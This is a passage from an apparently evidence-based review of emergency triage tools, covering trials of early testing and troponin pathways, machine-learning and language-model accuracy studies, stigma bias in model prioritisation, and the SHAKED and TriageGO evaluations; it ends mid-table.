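Most of the delay in treating testicular torsion happens before boys reach the hospital, which limits what any triage tool can do. In *A Retrospective Analysis of Intervention for Testicular Torsion*, a study of 21 boys, those whose testicle survived had been in pain for an average of 17 hours before they arrived, compared with 60 hours for those who lost it. The boys who lost a testicle also waited longer for an ultrasound. A boy who arrives two hours after the pain starts has time for an ordinary wait, but one who arrives after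 five hours has very little time left.

### Misses by urgency and rule-out tools

An urgency tool can make a patient it misses wait longer, either by lowering the patient's acuity level or by moving other patients ahead. Mastrianni and colleagues saw the second effect when they simulated two tools at once, one of which flagged patients with blocked arteries. When that tool was set so strictly that it flagged nobody, patients with blocked arteries waited longer than they would have with no software, because patients flagged by the other tool went first.

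If a rule-out tool misses a patient's testicular torsion, he could go home without a scan. His treatment is then delayed until the pain brings him back. If he first came in two hours after the pain started and returned the next day, his chance of keeping the testicle would have dropped from about 97% to about 40%.

A tool for ordering tests early can gradually start to affect who is seen first, without anyone deciding it should. Doctors can deal quickly with a child whose results are ready, so on a busy shift they may see those children first. Unflagged children would then wait longer for a doctor as well as for a scan. A hospital could detect this by tracking how long unflagged patients at each acuity level wait to be seen.

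### Safeguards for unflagged patients

Hospitals can run the model again while patients wait, in case their condition has changed. St Emlyn's describes a study by Rizer and colleagues of more than 173,000 admissions at five American hospitals, in which 3.6% of patients waiting for a bed soon needed a higher level of care. Of those who deteriorated, 13.0% died within 28 days, compared with 3.9% of the others. The admitted patients in the study were sicker than most people in a waiting room, and the study didn't test whether repeat scoring would have helped them.

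Repeat scoring is useful only if someone collects new information, because running the Toronto models again on the same triage data would give almost the same answer. A nurse would have to measure the vital signs again, which takes time on the shifts when waits are longest. Each run also adds another chance of a false alarm. If each run flags 1% of healthy patients, three runs could flag up to 3% of them.

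A simple time limit may be more practical for torsion. SickKids already uses a one-hour alert for signs of torsion. Since one hour is shorter than the 78-minute average, the alert would go off for some boys the model didn't flag before a clinician ordered their scan.

A random audit of unflagged patients can estimate how many cases the model misses, because it checks people whom neither the model nor a later event has singled out. With about 276 missed testicular cases among some 77,000 unflagged visits, though, a reviewer who read 1,000 random charts would find only three or four. If 2,000 of those visits were by boys with pain in the groin or lower abdomen, and included nearly all the misses, a random 200 of those boys' charts would contain about 28. An audit comes too late for the boys it finds, but it can show a hospital that its threshold is too strict or that staff have begun to rely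 on the absence of a flag.

Nurses should also be free to order the test or raise the acuity level whatever the model does. This is easy to allow and essential to the fallback argument, but the evidence suggests that permission alone isn't enough. The doctors in the ChatGPT trial could reject any suggestion, yet the planted errors still lowered their scores. Nurses also make mistakes without any software. AONL's *Study: ED triage nurses exhibit cognitive biases* reports that when 208 emergency nurses read a description of a patient in the most severe category, only 51% chose the response that the researchers considered free of bias.

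It is even harder for a nurse to override the model when it has missed a patient, because there is no alert to disagree with. A hospital could ask nurses to record which tests they expect a patient to need before they see what the model has ordered. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* gives this idea some indirect support. Its participants interpreted X-rays before seeing the AI's result. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points (9.6 among students), and some abandoned a correct answer. The drop was far smaller than in the mammogram experiment, although the tasks differed too much for a fair comparison.

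## Trials of earlier and faster testing without machine learning

Simulations of triage models usually assume that ordering a test sooner lets the patient leave sooner. Hospitals have tested this assumption without a model, by letting staff order tests while patients were still in the waiting room or by repeating a blood test after a shorter interval. In the largest trial, test results came almost two hours sooner, but visits were no shorter.

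### Tests ordered at triage

*Initiating Diagnostic Studies on Patients With Abdominal Pain in the Waiting Room* (Begaz, Elashoff and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomized trial at a public hospital in Los Angeles. The trial enrolled 1,659 stable adults with abdominal pain at times when every bed in the emergency department was full. A clinician briefly examined each patient and, for a random half, could also order blood tests and scans immediately.

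Early testing cut the average visit by 42 minutes (95% confidence interval 22 to 63), from about eight and a half hours. Patients tested early spent 31 fewer minutes in a bed, and 9% left before their care was complete, compared with 13% of other patients. They also had more kinds of test, an average of 2.59 compared with 2.03. Some of the extra tests were probably unnecessary, because the clinician had to guess after a brief look at the patient which tests a colleague would want hours later.

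Reviews give different estimates of how much time triage nurses save by ordering tests. Soster, Anschau and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced triage protocols in the emergency department*, pooled seven randomised trials with 8,229 patients and reported a 36-minute reduction. But they print the result as −0.36, which is only 22 minutes if the unit is hours. *Impact of employing primary healthcare professionals in emergency department triage* reports a 15-minute reduction in eight randomised trials of triage staff with wider powers. The reduction was 63 minutes in three studies that compared departments before and after such a change, so weaker designs may exaggerate the benefit.

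*Triage Nurse-Ordered Testing in the Emergency Department Setting* (2021) found no clinically meaningful reduction in length of stay. AAEM (2020), a society of American emergency physicians, calls the saving small and advises departments to weigh it against the risk of extra tests. ACI's *Emergency department model of care* (2023), written for hospitals in New South Wales, calls the evidence for shorter stays strong. Part of the disagreement is about whether saving 15 to 40 minutes matters in a visit that lasts many hours. It probably does in a full department, though staff can bring a test forward by hours, which is far more than the time saved on the visit.

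The effect also varies by condition, which the average doesn't show. Relias Media's *Nurse driven protocols reduce lengths of stay for some ED patients* describes a trial of six nurse-initiated protocols in a crowded inner-city department. Patients with chest pain had their troponin test 79 minutes sooner. Visits were almost four hours shorter for patients with a broken hip or vaginal bleeding. Ordering early may have helped so much with broken hips because the X-ray largely determines what happens next.

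Soster and colleagues found no increase in the number of tests (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.38). However, four of the five trials behind this result were about X-rays, which nurses order about as accurately as doctors. Nurses are only moderately accurate at ordering laboratory tests, according to the 2021 review. *Impact of Care Initiation Model on Emergency Department Orders and Operational Metrics* found no significant rise in laboratory orders when a physician assistant placed them early, but cites two studies in which triage nurses ordered more tests than doctors. X-rays would make up only about 2% of the early orders that the Toronto models place, so Soster and colleagues' result is weak evidence about the other 98%.

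There is very little evidence on missed conditions. Soster and colleagues conclude that ordering at triage is safe, but they analysed only length of stay, number of tests and satisfaction. *Exploring the implementation of nurses’ advanced competencies in emergency departments* (Franchini, Malerba and colleagues, 2025) found 25 studies of triage nurse ordering, but its summary of the practice's safety is based mainly on the absence of adverse events after nurses gave drugs for pain or nausea. The drop in patients leaving early in Los Angeles is indirect evidence of a benefit, since some patients who leave are seriously ill.

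### A second troponin test after one hour instead of three

Much larger trials exist for chest pain. Troponin levels can still be normal soon after a heart attack begins, so doctors often measure them twice and look for a rise, which suggests a heart attack. One hour is the preferred interval in European guidelines, but many hospitals still wait three. Boeddinghaus, Bima and colleagues (2026) describe the design of PRESC1SE-MI, a stepped-wedge trial in hospitals that waited three hours. Every hospital started on the old pathway and switched to the new one at a randomly assigned time.

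*The Lancet* published the results in August 2026. The trial covered 67,624 visits to 20 hospitals in 11 countries, according to the European Society of Cardiology (2026), although the University of Basel (2026), which helped to run the trial, counts 19 hospitals in ten countries. Within 30 days, 1.1% of patients on the one-hour pathway had died or had a new heart attack, compared with 1.2% on the three-hour pathway. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.13), which met the trial's standard for showing that the one-hour pathway was not meaningfully worse. AlphaGalileo's *Suspected Heart Attack* reports that deaths and heart attacks gave contrasting results when the team analysed them separately, which makes the combined figure a little less reassuring.

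The median stay in the emergency department was 309 minutes on both pathways, and doctors did not send more patients home directly. The investigators had planned for at least a 90% chance of detecting the reduction they were looking for, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

Jasper Boeddinghaus, one of the trial's leaders, thinks that specialist review, admission procedures and the supply of beds may matter more than the timing of the test. Staff also struggled to keep to the new schedule, and took only about a third of the second samples within the recommended time. The median second test still came nearly two hours sooner than before, so late sampling doesn't explain the result. For a typical patient who needed a second test, something else determined when they left.

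Other trials had similar results. In *Rapid Acute Coronary Syndrome Evaluation Over One Hour With High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* (2024), which covered 32,609 patients at nine American departments, 57.8% of patients on the one-hour protocol went home and neither died nor had a heart attack in the next 30 days, compared with 59.5% on the three-hour protocol. The European Society of Cardiology's *PRESC1SE-MI and meta-analysis* pooled five randomised trials with 110,933 visits and found no reduction in the average stay and no increase in direct discharges. Its estimate of safety remained imprecise.

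An English trial of 3,543 patients shows how a department can lose the time it gains from faster testing. ReachMD's *0/1-Hour vs 0/3-Hour Troponin Pathways in Suspected ACS* (2026) reports that 21.8% of patients on the one-hour pathway went home within four hours, compared with 19.2% on the three-hour pathway (P = 0.07). The investigators partly blamed the laboratory, which typically took 81 minutes to return a result, but that can't be the whole explanation because the delay affected both groups equally. If staff took the samples on time, the second result would have come about 140 minutes after the first sample on the one-hour pathway and 260 minutes after it on the three-hour pathway. The department mostly failed to use this two-hour advantage.

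The same trial's safety results were less reassuring. Judged by cardiac events over the next 30 days, doctors' decisions had a sensitivity of 93.7% on the one-hour pathway and 89.5% on the three-hour pathway. Doctors therefore sent home about 6% to 10% of the patients who had a cardiac event in that period. The difference between the pathways could be due to chance.

### Trials in which stays did shorten

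*High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin on Presentation to Rule Out Myocardial Infarction* (Anand, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports a very different result. The paper describes HiSTORIC, a stepped-wedge trial at seven Scottish hospitals with 31,492 patients whose first troponin result was in the normal range. Under the old pathway, doctors ruled out a heart attack only if troponin was normal at least six hours after symptoms began, so many patients had to wait for a second test. Under the new pathway, doctors ruled out a heart attack if the first result was below 5 nanograms per litre, unless symptoms had begun within the previous two hours. Other patients had a second test three hours after arriving.

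The average hospital stay fell from 10.1 to 6.8 hours, and the share of patients who went home from the emergency department rose from 50% to 71%. After adjustment for season and changes over time, the drop in length of stay was about 2.2 hours instead of 3.3.

Several hospitals in the HiSTORIC trial did not switch to the new pathway on their randomly assigned dates, so the trial is weaker evidence than its size suggests. *Divergent confidence intervals among pre-specified analyses in the HiSTORIC stepped wedge trial* (Parker, Keerie and colleagues, 2022) reports shorter stays in every planned analysis except the one that used the assigned dates, which has little value because those hospitals did not follow them. The safety result varied much more between analyses. The new pathway roughly doubled the odds of a heart attack or cardiac death within 30 days of arrival in the main analysis, but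 roughly halved them in an analysis that compared the same months of the year. There were only 113 such events in total, so neither estimate deserves much confidence. After a year, the adjusted odds were almost equal with and without the new pathway (odds ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.40).

Greenslade, Parsonage and colleagues (2026), in *The Limit of Detection in the Emergency Department Trial (LEGEND)*, tested an even lower cut-off at four Australian departments. If the first result was 2 nanograms per litre or less, the doctor discussed the remaining risk with the patient, who could then go home. Patients with this result left hospital 3.6 hours sooner on average, and the share who went home safely within four hours rose by 22.9 percentage points. They also had less cardiac testing, with no increase in cardiac events. The trial ran from August 2019 to July 2020. More of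 the hospitals had switched to the new cut-off by the time the pandemic arrived, so quieter departments may account for some of the time saved.

In both trials, a single low result could end the work-up, which spared the patient a second blood sample, the wait for it and, in many cases, a bed on a ward. PRESC1SE-MI moved the second test forward but left the other steps in place. The LEGEND figures support this explanation. Lesnick reports in a summary for JournalFeed that time in the emergency department fell by 97 minutes, so more than half of the 3.6 hours saved was time that patients would otherwise have spent elsewhere in the hospital.

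A later analysis of HiSTORIC complicates the explanation. *Safety of Using Risk Stratification Along With High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* (2025) divides the patients by their first result:

| First troponin result | Hospital stay before | Hospital stay after | Sent home from the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 ng/L | 6.9 hours | 4.7 hours | 62% before, 83% after |
| 5 ng/L or more, but still normal | 15.8 hours | 11.0 hours | 36% before, 55% after |

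The second group still needed another test under the new pathway, yet saved more than twice as many hours, probably because the old second test came so late that patients often had to move to a ward to wait for it. Across the trial, the median gap between the first two tests fell from 455 to 229 minutes, short enough for more patients to finish their work-up in the emergency department. Testing earlier can therefore also remove a step from a patient's care if it avoids an admission. Reducing the interval from three hours to one did not have this effect in PRESC1SE-MI.

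Anand and colleagues discuss two smaller trials with mixed results. In LoDED, with 632 patients, a single-test strategy did not increase the share who went home within four hours. The patients were at low risk and had normal ECGs, so doctors may already have been willing to send them home early. In RAPID-TnT, with 3,378 patients, a one-hour pathway shortened the stay by 60 minutes compared with a three-hour one, so the wait between tests evidently does delay patients in some departments.

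### When an earlier order shortens the visit

Speeding up one step of a visit saves little time if another step is the bottleneck. The European Society of Cardiology (2024) reported on a trial of a bedside troponin test in one Norwegian emergency department. The test took eight minutes, compared with about an hour in the laboratory. Across all 1,494 patients, the median stay fell only from 180 to 174 minutes. Among patients who saw a doctor within an hour, it fell from 162 to 147 minutes. For the rest, a faster result mostly meant a longer wait between the result and seeing the doctor.

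The same reasoning applies to a test at triage. Let W be the wait from triage until a doctor sees the patient, and T the time from ordering a test to getting the result. On the standard pathway, the doctor orders the test at the first consultation, so the result arrives after W + T. If the order goes in at triage, the two waits overlap, and the doctor has both the patient and the result after whichever is longer. The time saved is

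W + T − max(W, T) = min(W, T),

which is the shorter of the two waits.

In Toronto, clinicians ordered the tests an average of 165 minutes after triage. If a test takes 45 minutes, ordering it at triage saves only 45 minutes, because the child still waits 165 minutes for the doctor. Only a test that takes at least 165 minutes would save the full 165. The Los Angeles trial fits this pattern. Patients in the comparison group spent nearly four hours of their visit outside a bed, but testing patients during that time saved only 42 minutes.

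The formula leaves out some possible gains. On the standard pathway, a doctor who has moved on to other patients may take half an hour to return after the result arrives, and an early order could save that time too. Ordering urine tests early may save more time than ordering most other tests early, because T includes the time a small child takes to produce a sample, and the family can collect it while they wait. A child who leaves a room sooner also frees it for the next patient. The Los Angeles trial could not fully measure this benefit, because patients in both groups used the same beds.

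To save more than T, a hospital has to act on the result before the doctor sees the patient. For example, an ultrasound that shows a twisted testicle could go straight to a surgeon, so the boy would not have to wait for an emergency doctor first. Developers could estimate the savings in ordinary cases from past records by taking the shorter of W and T for each visit, if the hospital logs the times of the order, the result and the first consultation.

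## Accuracy studies of models that assign urgency

An urgency tool can directly shorten or lengthen the wait for a doctor, while ordering a test early has little effect on it. Most studies of urgency tools measure a model's accuracy on past visits, comparing its ratings with either what later happened to the patients or the urgency level that staff chose at the time.

### Models that predict critical illness

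The systematic review by Ashour and El-Banna (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, October 2026) covers 27 studies. Fourteen evaluate machine-learning models, and the others deal with video and telephone triage, symptom checkers for patients and similar software. Only four studies, dating from 2018 to 2021, were similar enough to pool. All four used triage data to predict which adults would need critical care or deteriorate.

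The models' pooled AUROC, or chance of ranking a patient who became critically ill above one who did not, was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). Conventional triage in the same studies scored between 0.740 and 0.797. Part of this gap arises because conventional triage has only five levels, so many pairs of patients tie, and each tie counts as half right. A nurse who judged patients as well as the model but had to assign one of five levels would still score lower.

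A new hospital could get a noticeably different AUROC, since the review's prediction interval for future settings runs from 0.803 to 0.922. Much of the variation comes from one study that used a large national registry. Without that study, the pooled AUROC is 0.865 and the prediction interval narrows to 0.828–0.895.

The quality of the studies is a bigger concern. Ashour and El-Banna rated six of 14 prediction-model studies at high risk of bias, seven at unclear risk and one at low risk. The problems were mostly in the analysis. Few studies checked calibration properly, and few tested the model outside the hospital that supplied its training data. The only randomised trial among the 27 studies tested telephone triage in general practice, so the review contains no randomised evidence on machine-learning triage.

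### How many patients a model with a high AUROC misses

Suppose a waiting room holds 22 patients, two of whom are critically ill. Model X ranks the two ill patients first and sixth, and model Y ranks them third and fourth. Each model ranks the ill patient higher in 36 of the 40 possible pairs of one ill and one well patient, so both have an AUROC of 0.90. If staff bring forward the two highest-scoring patients, they find one ill patient using X and none using Y. If they bring forward four, they find one using X and both using Y.

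The number of misses also depends on the threshold. The table below shows the expected results for a model with the review's pooled AUROC of 0.874 in 10,000 visits, 500 of them by critically ill patients. It assumes that the model's scores follow a bell curve of the same width for critically ill patients and for everyone else, which real scores only approximate.

| Specificity at the threshold | Critically ill patients missed | Other patients flagged |
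|---|---|---|
| 95% | 255 | 475 |
| 80% | 109 | 1,900 |
| 60% | 43 | 3,800 |

The same model could miss half of the critically ill patients or fewer than a tenth of them, and a hospital can't tell from the AUROC alone which to expect.

Pérez, Galindo Osorio and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten studies in their meta-analysis, *Machine learning to predict hospital admission at triage in paediatric emergency care*. They found a summary AUROC of 0.84, which they call high diagnostic accuracy, with a summary sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 79%. If 1,000 of 10,000 children needed admission, a model with those figures would miss 250 of them and flag 1,890 children who did not, so only 28% of its flags would be right. That may be good enough for estimating how many beds a hospital will need tonight, but it is a poor basis for telling a family that their child can wait.

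The studies also counted a prediction as correct if it matched the doctor's decision to admit, which is easier to predict than illness. Hospitals differ in whom they admit, and a child may stay overnight because the family lives far away. Pérez and colleagues rated six of the ten studies at high risk of bias.

### A projection for 10,000 visits

Ashour and El-Banna tried to express accuracy as numbers of patients. In their scenario, machine-learning triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits than conventional triage, but would cause 45 to 120 more false escalations, in which staff treat patients as more urgent than they are.

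The reviewers took the sensitivity and specificity that a study reported at a stated threshold, multiplied them by the numbers of ill and well patients, respectively, in 10,000 visits, and subtracted the results for conventional triage. Where a study didn't report how common critical illness was, they typically assumed 5% to 10%. At 5%, the scenario implies that sensitivity is 2.4 to 7.6 percentage points higher than with conventional triage, and specificity about 0.5 to 1.3 points lower.

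Each avoided miss could bring anywhere from about one extra false escalation (45 for 38) to ten (120 for 12). The true range may be narrower, since the settings that avoid the most misses probably also cause the most false escalations. By the threshold formula, even ten false escalations per avoided miss is worthwhile if missing a critical illness is more than ten times as bad as a needless escalation. Most doctors would probably say it is, at least when the department isn't full.

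Under this scenario, a department with 200 visits a day would find one more critically ill patient every one to four days and make roughly one to two and a half extra false escalations a day. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but it is a projection that no hospital has observed. The projection assumes that staff follow every recommendation and that nurses would never have corrected a wrong level later in the visit.

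The inputs to the scenario analyses don't fit the headline very well either. They come from six studies, of which two are about detecting sepsis or infection, one predicts hospital admission and one covers only children. A model's sensitivity for sepsis is a poor guide to how well it would detect a stroke or a torn aorta. Doubling the assumed share of critically ill patients also doubles the number of avoided misses, even if the model stays the same. Ashour and El-Banna call the results illustrative and warn against reading them as observed effects.

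### Seven language models and 39,375 patients

The models in the review learned from emergency records. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from a wide range of text and can suggest an acuity level from a written description without training on the hospital's own patients. This could help hospitals with incomplete records. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found language models more robust than conventional machine learning when data were missing or the mix of patients changed. They also examined how the models treat patients of different combinations of sex and race, and their title describes the bias as pervasive.

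Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) point out that most tests of language models for triage have used invented cases or small, hand-picked sets of records. In February 2026, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues published a much larger test on real patients, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, which used 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, between June 2024 and July 2025. Emergency doctors had assigned each patient an Emergency Severity Index level on arrival. The team converted the records into short English descriptions, with the patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, and gave all seven models the same instructions.

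The table shows how closely each model matched the doctors. Weighted kappa measures agreement, penalising large disagreements more than small ones. A score of 0 is the level expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. A negative average difference means the model rated patients as more urgent than the doctors did.

| Model | Same level as the doctor | Weighted kappa | Average difference in levels |
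|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 59.4% | 0.467 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.6% | 0.465 | −0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 0.402 | −0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 36.7% | 0.304 | −0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 34.2% | 0.261 | −0.74 |
| ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 39.5% | 0.258 | −0.26 |
| ChatGPT-5 Instant | 40.1% | 0.176 | −0.15 |

According to the paper's abstract, Claude Sonnet 4 had the same level of agreement as DeepSeek, but DeepSeek did better in both the detailed results and a direct comparison on the same patients.

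Nedos and colleagues don't report what share of patients each model under-triaged or over-triaged. Assuming that every disagreement was by exactly one level gives a rough estimate for some models. DeepSeek would then have over-triaged about 31% of patients and under-triaged 9%, compared with 37% and 22% for ChatGPT-5 Instant. ChatGPT-5 Instant has the smallest average difference in the table mainly because its over-triage and under-triage cancel out. The assumption can't hold for Qwen or Grok. Qwen disagreed with the doctors on 63.3% of patients yet averaged 0.67 levels too urgent, so some of its ratings must have been off by two levels or more.

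When a model disagreed with a doctor, the doctor may have been wrong. The team used the urgency levels doctors assigned as the correct answer and did not follow the patients to see who became seriously ill. In about a third of visits at Kaiser Permanente, the level the nurse assigned did not match the care the patient went on to need. If Greek doctors make similar errors, a model that avoided those errors would score worse in this study. The models were also at a disadvantage because the doctors could see the patients, while the models had only what the doctors wrote down.

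The models were much better at identifying the affected part of the body than at judging how ill the patient was. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at choosing a clinic for each patient. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV and has a maximum of 1, was 0.87 for ophthalmology and 0.85 for paediatrics. It was only 0.19 for the shock room, where the hospital treats its sickest patients, and 0.24 for the fast track, which handles minor problems. A triage tool most needs to be reliable for these two groups, but Claude often sent patients from both to internal medicine instead.

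The team also excluded 2.1% of cases for ChatGPT-5 Thinking and 9.6% for DeepSeek because the answers were unusable, for instance when the model named a clinic that doesn't exist. Software could catch most of these errors and prompt the model again, but a hospital would still need a nurse ready to triage the patients left without a valid answer. All these results are for models from 2025, whose developers have since released newer versions, and each model had only one fixed set of instructions.

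### Whether language models are too cautious

Early results suggested that language models could rank patients well but recommended too much care. In 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that GPT-4, with no extra medical training, had picked the sicker patient in 89% of pairs drawn from emergency records. Accuracy on such pairs is essentially what the AUROC measures, so the result has the same limitation.

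The same San Francisco researchers then gave GPT models doctors' notes from emergency visits and asked whether each patient needed admission, X-rays or other scans, or antibiotics. The models recommended all three too often. A department that followed their advice would have missed few patients who needed care, but it would have ordered many unnecessary tests and admitted many people who could have gone home.

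This pattern doesn't hold for every newer model in the Greek study. On average, all seven models rated patients as more urgent than doctors did, but their admission recommendations differed widely. Qwen 3 recommended admission for about 79% of the patients whom doctors admitted, but discharge for only 57% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4 was more balanced, at about 75% and 76%. ChatGPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of admitted patients, and ChatGPT-5 Thinking also missed more admissions than it wrongly recommended.

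ChatGPT-5 Instant rated patients as slightly more urgent than the doctors did, but recommended discharge for most of those who needed admission. A model that errs towards caution on one question may not do so on the next, even within the same answer, so a hospital would have to test each decision separately and test again whenever the developer changed the model.

Patients can also get triage advice at home from language models such as ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* summarises a test with 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented under 16 conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Such a miss resembles one by a rule-out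 tool, because a patient who stays at home never reaches the triage nurse.

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect normal use. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said the chatbot is meant for longer conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, whereas the test asked for a recommendation from a single message. This may explain some of the misses, but a patient who gets a reassuring first answer may see no reason to continue.

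Models have done much better in other tests on written cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (October 2026) reports that six models chose the right level of care in 89% of responses to 50 urology cases. The models generally recognised the emergencies, which made up half the cases. Most of their errors were between patients who needed an ordinary appointment and those who could stay at home. A real clinic sees a far higher share of minor problems, so the models would probably be less accurate there.

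### When a record labels the patient

Besides symptoms, a triage nurse may record that a patient comes to the department often or has had psychiatric emergencies, and staff sometimes take such patients less seriously. In 2026, Philip Jarrett, Andrew Jamieson and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas tested whether language models also give patients lower priority when their notes include such details. Their study, "Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization", appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*.

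*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study that tested models on real emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Each comparison involved two patients who had looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. With neutral records, the models picked the one who got worse much more often than chance would predict. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's record and checked whether the model changed its choice. They ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail.

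Describing the patient as a frequent visitor caused harmful changes in every model and at both hospitals. It made the model switch its choice away from the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect. The results varied considerably between models, and Alexander does not name them, so a hospital can't use the figures to predict how a particular product would behave.

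These percentages don't show how much worse the models would be overall. The team added the frequent-visitor label to the patient who deteriorated, so a model that ranked frequent visitors lower could only lose accuracy. If the other patient had been given the label, the same tendency would have helped the model choose correctly. Frequent visitors might also have a lower risk on average, in which case giving some weight to the label would be reasonable.

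The team avoided this problem in a second comparison by describing the same fact in two ways, for example calling a patient a heavy user of the emergency department or an established patient with several chronic conditions. The stigmatising version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The two phrases aren't perfectly equivalent, since chronic conditions are themselves a reason for concern, but the consistent difference suggests that both the wording and the information affected the models' output.

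Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, found a similar effect outside triage. They tested nine language models and found that a single stigmatising sentence in a clinical note was enough to alter treatment decisions, often towards less aggressive care. The two studies suggest a particular danger for urgency tools. If a nurse's dismissive note leads the model to recommend a lower urgency level, the recommendation can look like an independent second opinion when it only reflects the nurse's attitude.

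Before using a model, hospitals could test for this by running old records through it twice, with and without such phrases, and counting how many patients drop an urgency level. Removing the phrases from the input would be simpler but could discard useful information, because a history of suicide attempts matters a great deal when a patient arrives drowsy and confused.

### SHAKED: a first test in a working department

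Nearly all of these studies used past or invented cases. SHAKED, a system built on several language models, is one of the few that researchers have evaluated while doctors were using it with patients. At Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel, it analyses patients' data, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and points out complex or unusual cases, so it has a broader role than a tool that only recommends an acuity level.

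*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week evaluation of SHAKED that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. It covered 1,138 patients in two emergency units working in parallel, only one of which had the system. The average stay was 4.9 hours in both units (P = 0.99). The time needed for a specialist consultation was 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with SHAKED, but this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.077). Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the investigators found no adverse events.

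The developers had made much larger claims a few weeks earlier. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), published in July, reported their claim that SHAKED had already cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. The P value in the evaluation implies a 95% confidence interval from a saving of about 20 minutes to a delay of about one minute, which excludes a 25-minute saving. The two figures may measure slightly different waits. Admitting patients an hour sooner could also leave their total stay unchanged if they then waited longer for a ward bed. Still, the evaluation's figures deserve more weight because it has a comparison group.

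The share of doctors who used the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks of the study, and each additional hour on shift reduced the odds of a doctor opening it by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 12% chance six hours later. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but fatigue can't explain all of the drop over four weeks, because shifts presumably did not get longer. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or doctors decided that they rarely learned anything new from the advice. They were more likely to use the system when they needed a radiology consultation.

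Low use also makes the results on waiting times hard to interpret. If SHAKED saved 20 minutes for each patient whose doctor opened it, and doctors opened it for half of the patients, the average saving would be 10 minutes. Readers can't tell from the study whether SHAKED does little or would help if doctors used it. The difference may not matter to a hospital deciding whether to buy it, since either way its patients would wait about as long as before.

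The evaluation followed stage 1 of DECIDE-AI, a framework for early, small-scale tests of AI in live care. The main purpose of such tests is to find practical problems before a larger trial. Outcomes may have differed between the units because of their staff or patients as well as the software. The sample was also too small to establish safety. Even if all 1,138 patients had been in the unit with SHAKED and none had an adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 0.26%, by the rule of three. Doctors used SHAKED for far fewer patients than that, so the upper limit should be higher.

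The review of 100 outputs has a similar weakness. One inappropriate output in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. An appropriate suggestion can also be incomplete. If SHAKED suggested tests for a stomach ulcer in a patient who was having a heart attack, a reviewer who saw only the first symptoms might find the advice sensible. To count such misses, the investigators would need every patient's final diagnosis, including those of patients who went home.

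## Before-and-after studies of triage tools in use

SHAKED had little measurable effect on waiting times, perhaps because most doctors stopped opening it. TriageGO, a tool for assessing urgency from Johns Hopkins University, is harder to ignore because its recommendation appears in the patient's record as the triage nurse is choosing an acuity level. Hospitals in Maryland, Florida and Connecticut were using it in late 2022, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022).

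The main study of the tool's effects comes from Yale New Haven Health, a Connecticut hospital group. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) compared the 180 days before each of three emergency departments introduced the tool with the 180 days after, covering 174,648 visits in total.

### From predicted risks to an acuity level

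The tool uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, existing medical problems and means of arrival. From these, models trained on each hospital's own records estimate the risks of critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery (an operation within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next) and admission to hospital for any reason.

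Levin, Steinhart and colleagues explain in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* how the tool turns these risks into a recommendation. If a patient's risk of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. For everyone else, it chooses level 3, 4 or 5 based on the risk of admission. Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommended level with a short plain-language explanation, and can assign a different level.

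TriageGO's lower levels mean something different from those of the Emergency Severity Index. Under the index, a healthy 25-year-old with mild abdominal pain who needs a blood test and an ultrasound is a level 3, because those are two kinds of resource. The same patient will very probably go home, so TriageGO could recommend level 4. That would count as under-triage under the scoring that Sax and colleagues used at Kaiser Permanente.

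The tool's designers wanted more patients placed at the less urgent levels. ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023) reports that 50% to 70% of American emergency patients are placed at level 3. These patients wait a long time because they are neither seen within minutes, as level 1 and 2 patients are, nor sent to the fast track, as level 4 and 5 patients often are. Scott Levin, who helped to develop the tool, told Johns Hopkins Medicine that it lets nurses "confidently identify a larger group of those low risk patients".

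### Results at Yale

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
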